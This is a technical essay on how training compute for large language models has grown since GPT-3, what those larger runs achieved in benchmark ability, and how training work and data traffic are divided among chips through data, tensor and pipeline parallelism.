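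The estimate of 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, comes from informal reasoning about hardware. By late 2025 a leading company could plausibly have used the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for one training run. Those chips have a combined peak of about 4 × 10^20 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so three months at 40% utilization would give 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic used that many chips or trained for that long.

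The FLOP count also depends on the number format. An H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI does not adjust its totals for the difference. The same chips running for the same time in 16-bit arithmetic would have done about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Part of the apparent jump from Grok 4 to the models of 2026 could therefore come from lower-precision operations.

### Where the extra compute came from

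Epoch AI split the growth in the largest models' training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Together the three factors multiply to 3.6 a year, while compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Epoch attributes the gap to missing data, because it does not have all three quantities for every model. Utilization may also have improved by about 10% a year, but Epoch left it out because only 22 models have figures for it.

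The increase in training compute from GPT-3 to Grok 3 fits this pattern. An H100 is about eight times as fast as the V100s that trained GPT-3, so more chips, longer runs and better utilization together account for the remaining factor of 140 in the roughly thousandfold increase. A developer who gets most of the increase by adding chips also has to connect them, which is where Dettmers expected trouble.

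Training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way, so past some length a developer would do better to wait and start later with better tools. Epoch AI puts this limit at about nine months, with a 90% range of 6 to 14 months. In its data, run lengths have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, a little slower than in the longer series. At that pace the largest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Once run length stops growing, developers must add chips faster to keep compute rising at the same rate.

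The compute used to train leading language models is growing about five times a year, with a 90% range of four to six times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that pace, compute doubles every 5.2 months. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 3 was slower, at 4.4 times a year, because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. Microsoft's Turing-NLG, released three months earlier, used about a twentieth as much compute. GPT-3's unusual size also explains why Epoch reports a roughly 10,000-fold rise since 2020 in the trend among the five largest models, although no known run has used 10,000 times GPT-3's compute.

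### How large the models themselves have become

Parameter counts, the measure Perez used, have grown far more slowly than compute. The table below lists some of the largest models with published counts, followed by guesses for closed models. The last column shows how many times larger each model would have to be to reach 175 trillion parameters.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Factor short of 175 trillion | Status |
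|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM (Google) | Dec 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 97 billion | 150 | Published |
| PaLM (Google) | Apr 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | 320 | Published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 260 | Published, open weights |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | Apr 2025, preview | About 2 trillion | 288 billion | 90 | Published |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Jul 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 175 | Published, open weights |
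| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 235 | Published, open weights |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | About 1.8 trillion | Perhaps 200 billion | 100 | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Opus (Anthropic) | 2026 | About 5 trillion | Unknown | 35 | Musk's guess |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | 2026 | About 10 trillion | Unknown | 18 | Informal guess |

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and check its size. It has nearly six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3 uses. Its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times GPT-3's compute and less than a hundredth of Grok 3's. Measured by parameters used per token, model size has grown very little towards 175 trillion, a thousand times GPT-3's count. PaLM, the largest dense model in the table, uses three times as many as GPT-3,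 and Behemoth uses 1.6 times as many.

Most of the extra compute went into training on more text. Llama 3.1 405B used 120 times GPT-3's training compute because it had 2.3 times as many parameters and trained on 52 times as many tokens. Meta used about 39 tokens per parameter, nearly twice the 2022 Chinchilla ratio of about 20.

Some models have more parameters, but they come from experiments that used little compute per parameter. According to Our World in Data, the highest count in Epoch's records is 1.6 trillion, for QMoE. This is a compressed copy of Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model from January 2021 that took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute to train. Later that year, Alibaba trained the 10-trillion-parameter M6-10T on 512 chips in about ten days. That is about 14 chip-years, compared with the roughly 500 that Jones estimated for GPT-3.

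BaGuaLu, a system that Chinese researchers built in 2022 for training on a Sunway supercomputer, seems to be the closest anyone has come to Perez's number. They ran it on a model with 14.5 trillion parameters and reported that it could handle 174 trillion, almost exactly a thousand times as many as GPT-3 has. Their result concerned whether the machine could hold such a model and how fast it could run training steps. They did not train a model of that size until it was useful, which at the token counts in the previous section would have taken thousands of times more compute than any run up to then.

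The guesses for closed models deserve little weight individually. The GPT-4 figure comes from unconfirmed reports and a slide in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, referred to a mixture-of-experts GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters. The Opus figure is a competitor's guess, and the Mythos figure is based partly on how large a model would fit in the memory of the chips that Anthropic can use. Musk has also said that xAI is training models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. If that is right and xAI finishes them, the larger one would have 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but Perez's figure would still be about 18 times larger.

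## What the larger runs delivered in ability

Scaling laws predict a larger model's loss, but people use models for tasks, and they cannot tell from a 0.2 drop in loss whether a model will write better code. Forecasting that also requires knowing how loss relates to test scores.

### A forecast from 2020

Lukas Finnveden fitted such a relationship in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He took the scores that OpenAI had published for the eight models of the GPT-3 family, in 11 categories of task such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and put them on a common scale:

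normalized score = (score − score from guessing) / (best possible score − score from guessing)

On a test with four answer choices and a best possible score of 95%, a model that gets 60% right has a normalized score of 50%, because 60% is halfway between the 25% expected from guessing and the 95% ceiling. These ceilings were partly guesswork. Where human performance was known, the ceiling was set about 5% above it, and for translation it was chosen somewhat arbitrarily.

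Plotting these scores against model size would have understated the benefit of scaling, because OpenAI trained all eight models on the same amount of text. That was far more than the small models needed, so they did unusually well for their size. Finnveden instead plotted the scores against the logarithm of the loss, then used the 2020 scaling laws to find the combination of parameters and text that would reach each loss with the least compute. This assumes that two models with the same loss are about equally good at the tasks, however they reached it.

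Most categories improved at similar, steady rates. Arithmetic and unscrambling words were exceptions. Small models could not do them at all, but scores rose sharply at larger sizes. Even the full GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on a set of questions that people had written to fool language models. Finnveden extended the trends with straight lines and with S-curves, which flatten near the ceiling. He preferred the S-curves as a middle guess but thought they were more likely to be too low than too high.

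He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times more compute, which would have cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought an increase of 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough. Better software might lower the requirement about tenfold, even allowing for problems such as a shortage of text. He thought a model that scored this well could easily learn customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance, but probably could not automate most economic activity.

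Google's PaLM, trained with eight times GPT-3's compute, provided a first check on Finnveden's predictions. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) compares the model's scores with the curves he had fitted to the GPT-3 models alone. On average, PaLM's scores fell on the trend. It did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tests, and worse on factual questions, filling in missing words and working out what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden didn't rely much on the average because he had weighted the categories arbitrarily. Google had also improved its methods in the two years since GPT-3, so he thought that only matching the trend looked more like a shortfall.

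The check was also weak because Google had not published PaLM's loss, so Finnveden had to infer it from the 2020 laws just after Chinchilla had undermined them. One commenter compared the two sets of laws and estimated that 10^25 FLOP would now do what 10^27 would have done before. Finnveden agreed that the new laws should bring the milestones forward, but he disputed the calculation because it left out an adjustment he had already made for the extra text that large models need, and because the two groups had measured their losses in ways that were hard to compare.

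When GPT-4 came out, he had its scores on only a handful of the tests, so the solid comparison covers less than one of the three orders of magnitude. By then researchers had written harder tests, because a test that models have nearly solved cannot distinguish between strong models.

### The capability index

Because tests get replaced over time, Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on it, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (December 2024) scores 142.3, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists the leaders in September 2026 as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra leads mainly because of its mathematics results. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164.

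In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch estimate with data to September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

The timing of the index's rise does not fit well with larger training runs as the cause. The index rose by 24 points in about the two and a half years after GPT-4, but most state-of-the-art models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Compute for the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, but those runs did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat its rivals.

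The faster progress matches the arrival of reasoning models better. Researchers developed the methods for training them around September 2024, five months after the fitted date of the speedup. The scores are noisy enough that the fitted date could be off by that much, though better data or algorithms could also have started the rise. In any case, GPT-4 already used 67 times GPT-3's compute, so scores that start with GPT-4 cover only the last factor of 15 in a thousandfold increase.

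### Why the scores do not isolate scale

A developer that trains a larger model usually improves its training text and algorithms too, and does more post-training, the stage after pretraining that shapes how the model answers and works through problems. It may also let the model think longer before answering.

Part of what a new model gains comes from experiments that do not count towards its training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax, for periods in 2024 and 2025. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training text and models that the companies never released. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share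 of the arithmetic could be smaller than their share of spending.

Giving a model more time to think also raises its scores substantially. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better when both models wrote answers of the same length. Most of its gain came from using about 30 times as many tokens to reason. Across a wide range of models and tests, Ord finds that using 100 times as much computation per answer typically raises a score from about 20% to 80%.

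Developers sometimes change a model's post-training while keeping the same pretraining. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI probably built o3 and GPT-5.1 on the base model it had pretrained for GPT-4o. If he is right, OpenAI improved its models for well over a year without a new large pretraining run. This is an outsider's inference, since OpenAI has not published which models share a base.

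The software around a model can change its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), confirms that score for a setup with context-management features that OpenAI designed, but measured 62.7% with its own standard setup.

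### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Together they are the best-known argument against simply training larger models. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. The run needed more chips than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so the company split it across several, according to an interview with its chief system architect quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

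OpenAI charged $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and calls that a big disaster from OpenAI's perspective.

If GPT-5 had followed the old trend, its pretraining would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact amount is unknown. GPT-5 still beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

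Until late 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The new methods for reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a developer who starts at 100 to 1, tripling post-training adds 2% to total compute, while tripling pretraining roughly triples it. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older-style post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining. This tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies by test.

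That explains why a smaller model was attractive, but OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Post-training takes many trials, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and people have to design the problems and practice environments. Anthropic was ahead on coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Lower running costs may have helped the decision, but OpenAI could also have cut those by training a small model to imitate a large one.

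GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

OpenAI's choice to favor post-training for GPT-5 shows only that it brought more improvement per dollar in 2025, not that OpenAI expected little from further pretraining, as some commentators concluded. OpenAI would have made the same choice even if pretraining had lost none of its value, because post-training was starting from almost nothing. Epoch AI expected that advantage to disappear quickly. By one estimate, developers can increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, and at that pace it soon becomes a large part of the total training cost. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

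### The case that returns have run out

Two years after GPT-3, Gwern Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that "the curves have not bent", but allowed that scaling might disappoint in the next two years. GPT-4.5 did disappoint, which supported the sceptics. OpenAI trained it with ten times GPT-4's compute, but it cost 10 to 15 times as much to use as GPT-4o and was worse at coding than a smaller rival model. Developers' spending then also supported the sceptics' view, as they kept most of their best models close to GPT-4's scale.

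Ord goes on to argue that the gains from pretraining's replacement are running out too. The main new method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. OpenAI's o1 announcement included two charts of scores on a mathematics exam, one against reinforcement-learning compute and one against thinking time. A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since each tenfold increase in training compute added about half as much to the score, matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would take about 10,000 times more training compute.

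Later charts show the same pattern. A ten-thousandfold increase in training compute across o1 and o3 raised a similar exam score from about 26% to 88%. On other tests, o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched its performance with a third of the tokens. To compare this with pretraining, Ord uses estimates by Andy Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson that 100 times the training compute improves results about as much as 1,000 times the inference compute.

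| Gain in ability | More thinking per answer | More reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| From o1 to o3 | 3 times | 10 times |
| From 20% to 80% on the exam | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One generation of GPT (100 times the pretraining) | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The poor returns from reinforcement learning did not matter while it used little compute. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, using ten times more raises the total by only 9%. When the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point. Ord estimated in November 2025 that the compute used for reinforcement learning had already grown about a millionfold, while the total cost had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase, starting from Grok 4, would require five data centres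 the size of xAI's for each chip it had used, and five years of the world's electricity. He expected one or two more jumps from reinforcement learning, after which developers could get further gains only from longer answers, which cost more to generate.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer thinking is often the more efficient use of compute, but disputes Ord's numbers because his slopes come from a few points on charts without absolute compute figures, for early models on which OpenAI had little reason to save compute. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study, at far smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common older one.

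The slope matters a great deal because it sets the exponent in the compute needed for a given gain. If reinforcement learning became twice as effective per order of magnitude, a GPT-sized gain would take 1,000 times the compute instead of a million. That would still be extremely expensive for a developer already at Grok 4's balance of pre-training and reinforcement learning, but no longer absurd.

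Epoch AI also argues that the high cost of long answers is temporary, estimating that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold each year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Some of the measured fall in price may reflect small models that do better on tests than in use.

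Neither side's argument about reinforcement learning settles whether scaling up pretraining still improves models. Ord assumes those gains have stalled. If they haven't, his figures support returning to pretraining, because once the two stages use equal compute, scaling pretraining 100-fold takes far less compute than scaling reinforcement learning a million-fold.

The evidence on GPT-4.5 is better than its reception suggests. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, fits test scores to pretraining compute for the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months of 2024. Methods should not have changed much in that time. The models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so if Meta trained them on similar amounts of text, their compute spans a factor of about 400. The blogger extended the fit to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute,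 and GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. The comparison is between different companies' models, but it suggests that GPT-4.5 was about as good as its compute predicted. It was a poor buy because something cheaper had arrived.

### The larger models of 2026

In March 2026 a misconfigured website exposed Anthropic's drafts about a model called Claude Mythos. One described it as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models", according to BeFreed's *Claude Mythos* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from the drafts that Mythos would form a new, more expensive tier above Opus and was "dramatically" better than Claude Opus 4.6 at programming in Anthropic's own tests.

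A month later Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and conceded that it trailed Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). The comparison is useful because one company built both models at about the same time, so their methods and training text should differ less than usual. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with added safeguards, and reported that its lead over the company's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex.

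It remains unclear how much larger Mythos is. Nesov estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for its successor, Mythos 5, and thinks Mythos 5 probably used no more than four times the pretraining compute of Opus 4. Both estimates can hold only if Opus 4 used at least 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate. Mythos 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.6. That is consistent with a larger model, but the price also reflects what customers will pay. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Opus 4 has 3 trillion parameters and GPT-5 has 300 to 900 billion, compared with the 10 trillion guessed for Mythos.

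OpenAI also returned to larger runs. In April 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, called the model that became GPT-5.5 "a new pre-train", according to *GPT 6*, a log of reports about OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman told the newsletter Stratechery that it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

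OpenAI has not published how long the run took. At about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second per chip, 90 days at 40% utilization would be about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2,500 times GPT-3's compute and nearly four times GPT-4.5's. That would match Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6. We could not tell from this total how much of the compute went into pretraining, and OpenAI credits Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

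These models weaken the claim that pretraining could bring no further gains, because the companies with the best information chose to pay for larger models and got better ones. Mythos is the stronger evidence, since Anthropic had a smaller model of its own to compare it with. However, the gains are in line with the trend. Astra's four-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the capability index equals three or four months of progress at the recent pace, which has not risen since 2024. Scale may have helped sustain that pace as other sources of improvement became more expensive, or more post-training might have produced most of the same gains.

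### How much a thousandfold increase bought

Models trained with around 1,000 times GPT-3's compute are far more able than GPT-3, and test scores show no point in between where extra compute stopped helping. Measuring how much of the improvement came from compute would require training the same recipe at both scales on equally good text, then giving both models the same post-training and the same reasoning time. No developer has published that experiment at this scale. The Llama 3 family comes closest, but its smallest model has under a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, and its largest used only about an eighth of the compute needed to reach 1,000 times GPT-3's.

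The reasoning methods are one indication of how far better techniques can replace compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they substituted for a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which is a third of a thousandfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

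## How a training run is divided among chips, and what must travel between them

GPT-3 took hundreds of chip-years to train and was too big for the memory of any single chip of its time, so developers have to spread such a run over many chips. They split the work in four ways: by text, within each layer, by layer and by expert. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how much data each split sends between chips. They simplified the transformer to a stack of blocks, each with two matrices (tables of parameters). One matrix lengthens the list of numbers that represents a token, and the other returns it to its original length. They ignored the step in which tokens exchange information, because it usually takes little arithmetic compared with the matrices. They consider the list of four complete because chips can share one matrix multiplication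 only by dividing the tokens or the matrix. Any other split has to give chips different matrices, which differ only by layer and expert.

The formulas below use these symbols, two of which (N and L) had other meanings in the scaling laws:

- P is the number of parameters in the model.
- b is the number of tokens in a batch.
- d is the length of a token's list between blocks, and f is the length of the longer list inside a block, usually 4d.
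- L is the number of blocks.
- N is the number of parts that a split produces.

Each formula gives the total number of words that all the chips receive in one training step. A word is a single number, which takes two bytes in the 16-bit format common in training.

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports timings for a model of GPT-3's size on 1,536 A100 chips. The model has 96 layers, with d = 12,288 and f = 49,152. Each batch held 1,536 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 3.1 million tokens. The chips held 16 copies of the model, each spread over 96 chips. The calculations below treat each set of 96 chips as 12 groups of eight, since each server held eight chips.

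### Splitting the text: data parallelism

In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes its own share of the batch. In the example, each of the 16 copies takes 96 passages. The copies work independently until the backward pass gives them gradients. Each copy's gradients reflect only its own passages, so the copies must add them together before they update the parameters. Otherwise they would drift apart. The traffic per step is

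2 × P × (N − 1) words

or 5.25 trillion words for 16 copies of GPT-3, which is about 6.8 gigabytes per chip.

The batch size does not appear in this formula, so a bigger batch spreads the same traffic over more arithmetic. It also helps that chips can send most of the gradients during the backward pass, as Lamy-Poirier (2021) points out in *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism*. But the number of copies of the model cannot exceed the number of passages in the batch. Narayanan and colleagues note that GPT-3's batch of 1,536 passages allows at most 1,536 copies, though the model was trained on roughly 10,000 chips.

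### Adding up the gradients: all-reduce

The operation that adds the gradients and gives every copy the result is called an all-reduce. Suppose four chips each hold a gradient of four numbers:

| | 1st number | 2nd number | 3rd number | 4th number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Chip B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Chip C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip D | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 |

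In the first half of the operation, the reduce-scatter, each chip adds up one column. Chip A receives 5, 2 and 0 from the others and adds its own 1 to get 8. Chip B does the same for the second column, and so on. Each chip has now received three words and holds one finished total. In the second half, the all-gather, each chip sends its total to the other three, so each receives three more words. Each chip therefore receives six words for a gradient of four numbers, or 1.5 words per number. With N chips, the figure is 2(N − 1)/N, which is 1.98 for 100 chips and approaches two as N grows.

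No other way of exchanging messages between the chips would lower that figure. For a single column, collecting the contributions of N chips in one place takes at least N − 1 messages. At that point only one chip can have the total, and each of the other N − 1 needs at least one more message, which makes 2(N − 1) messages shared among N chips. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) cites a theorem by Patarasuk and Yuan with the same bound for the busiest chip. The number of rounds can also stay small. *Optimal, Non-pipelined Reduce-scatter and Allreduce Algorithms* (Träff, 2024) gives a method that completes the reduce-scatter on 1,024 chips in ten rounds without sending any extra data. Network switches that do the adding themselves can roughly halve what the chips receive, according to work that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite.

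### Splitting the optimizer's stored values

Data parallelism wastes memory because every copy of the model stores a full set of parameters, gradients and optimizer statistics. For each parameter, Adam, a standard optimizer for large models, keeps two running statistics and a high-precision copy of the parameter, which together take 12 bytes. The working copy of the parameter and its gradient take two bytes each, bringing the total to 16. One copy of GPT-3 therefore needs 2.8 terabytes during training, and one copy of Perez's 175-trillion-parameter model would need 2.8 petabytes, eight times as much as its parameters alone.

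*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of this by running the optimizer between the two halves of the all-reduce. After the reduce-scatter, each chip holds the finished gradient for 1/N of the parameters. It updates only those, so it needs the optimizer's values only for those. The all-gather then distributes the updated parameters instead of gradients. The chips send the same number of words, but each stores 12/N bytes of optimizer values per parameter instead of 12.

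For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, this cuts the memory needed per chip from 120 to 31.4 gigabytes. In tests on 64 chips with 32 gigabytes each, the largest model that would run rose from 1.3 billion to 6.2 billion parameters. Splitting the gradients in the same way cuts the 7.5-billion-parameter model's memory to 16.6 gigabytes per chip, again with no extra traffic.

Chips can also split the parameters, which lowers the figure to 1.9 gigabytes. But every chip must then fetch the missing parameters for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, so traffic rises from 2P to 3P words per copy. Lamy-Poirier adds that in a pipeline, chips would have to repeat these transfers for every small piece of the batch.

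### Splitting each matrix: tensor parallelism

In tensor parallelism, several chips split every matrix in a layer. Multiplying a matrix by a token's list produces a list of outputs, each of which is the sum of all the inputs after each is multiplied by its own parameter. If two chips each hold the parameters for half of the outputs, each can compute its half alone. If they instead each hold the parameters for half of the inputs, each gets only a partial sum for every output, and an all-reduce has to add the partial sums together.

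Developers usually split a block's first matrix by outputs and its second by inputs. Each chip's share of the first result then feeds straight into its share of the second matrix, so a block needs only one all-reduce in each direction. The traffic is 4 × b × L × d × (N − 1) words per step. With eight chips per layer, the example comes to 104 trillion words in total, or 135 gigabytes per chip, about 20 times the traffic for the gradients. Narayanan and colleagues' software does a separate all-reduce for the attention part of each layer, which doubles the traffic to 270 gigabytes per chip.

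A step in the test took about 21 seconds. Between servers, each chip could receive 25 gigabytes a second, so 270 gigabytes would take 11 seconds. The links inside a server are about 12 times as fast. Engineers call a group of chips joined by the fastest links a scale-up system, and the slower network between such groups the scale-out network. They keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up system where they can, because it sends data between chips in every layer, for every token, in both the forward and backward passes.

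For larger N, it becomes cheaper to cut the matrix both ways, into tiles. Each chip then exchanges partial sums only with the chips in its own row or column of tiles. The traffic is 4 × b × L × [f × (columns − 1) + d × (rows − 1)], where rows and columns count the tiles. It is lowest when the tiles are roughly square, and for large N it approaches

8 × b × L × √(d × f × N) words

so quadrupling the chips only doubles the traffic. With f = 4d and eight chips, tiles offer no saving at all. With 64 chips, tiles in 16 rows and four columns need 43% of the traffic of a one-way cut. The drawback is that cutting both ways doubles the number of delays in each layer, which matters when the messages are small.

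### Splitting the layers: pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds some of the layers and forms one stage. When a stage finishes with a token, it sends the token's list of d numbers, called its activations, to the next stage. On the backward pass, gradients of the same size travel the other way. The traffic is

2 × b × d × (N − 1) words

or 0.85 trillion words for 12 stages, which is 1.1 gigabytes per chip. The eight chips in a stage all hold the same activations, so each can send an eighth, and the receiving server can rebuild the full list over its fast internal links. Narayanan and colleagues gained up to 11% in speed from this trick.

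Pipelines are cheap in traffic but leave chips idle. A stage cannot start until the previous one has delivered something. If the whole batch moved through in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment, so developers cut it into m microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline. Take as the unit of time what one stage needs for one microbatch. On the forward pass, the last of N stages waits N − 1 units for the first microbatch to arrive and then works for m units. It is therefore idle for this share of the time:

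(N − 1) / (N − 1 + m)

The backward pass runs the same way in reverse, with the first stage waiting. All stages have equal work, so they are idle for the same share of the time, which engineers call the pipeline bubble. With four stages, the bubble is 75% for one microbatch, 43% (3/7) for four, and 9% for 32. In the GPT-3 example, each copy has 96 passages for its 12 stages, so with one passage per microbatch the bubble is 11/107, or 10%. Narayanan and colleagues give the bubble as a share of working time, (N − 1)/m, which is 11% here.

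The formula assumes that all stages take equally long, but in practice they often don't. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) reports total bubbles of up to 30% in current schedules, partly for this reason.

More microbatches would shrink the bubble, but Lamy-Poirier points out that data and pipeline parallelism compete for the same batch. If the developer in the example doubled the number of copies to 32, each would have only 48 passages, and the bubble would grow to 19%. Dividing the batch into smaller microbatches would make each chip load its parameters more often for the same amount of arithmetic.

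Schedules differ in memory use as well. The simplest one runs all the forward passes before any backward pass, so each stage has to keep the activations of all m microbatches. The usual alternative switches between one forward and one backward pass once the pipeline is full, which limits the number of microbatches in memory to N without changing the size of the bubble.

**Interleaving** shrinks the bubble by giving each stage several separate groups of layers. With 12 layers and three stages, the first stage would normally hold layers 1 to 4. With an interleaving factor i of 2, it holds layers 1, 2, 7 and 8, and every microbatch goes through the pipeline twice. Each visit to a stage takes half as long, so the last stage starts work sooner. If there are at least as many microbatches as stages, the idle share falls to (N − 1)/(N − 1 + i × m). In the GPT-3 example, a factor of 4 lowers it from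 10% to 3%. Interleaving also multiplies pipeline traffic by about i, which in this example means 47 crossings between stages per pass instead of 11. *MegaScale* (2024), a report on training with more than 10,000 chips, used a factor of 6 for a model with 175 billion parameters.

**Zero-bubble schedules.** *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) splits each stage's backward pass into two parts. The stage immediately computes the gradients for its inputs, which the previous stage needs for its own backward pass. It computes the gradients for its parameters, which aren't needed until the end of the step, when it would otherwise be idle. With at least 2N − 1 microbatches and about twice the activation memory, this can remove the bubble. A version that needs no extra memory cuts the bubble to a third.

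Both results assume that the forward pass and the two backward jobs take equal time. The times aren't quite equal, so Qi and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the best schedule given measured times. On a 28-billion-parameter model with 32 stages, the schedule it found was 30% faster than the one-forward-one-backward schedule with 96 microbatches and 14% faster with 256. The bubble formula predicts that removing all idle time would give gains of 32% and 12%, so it describes real pipelines fairly well, at least on 32 chips. The new schedule needed 74 gigabytes of memory per chip instead of 43.

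Later schedules build on these ideas. DeepSeek's DualPipe runs pipelines in both directions at once, according to *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026). Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism*, jointly schedule tensor and pipeline parallelism and report up to 12% more throughput on language models. *A Tabular Schedule Abstraction for Communication-Aware Evaluation of Pipeline-Parallel LLM Training* (2026) notes that a schedule with less idle time can still perform worse than another if it sends more data or uses more memory.

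### Splitting the experts: expert parallelism

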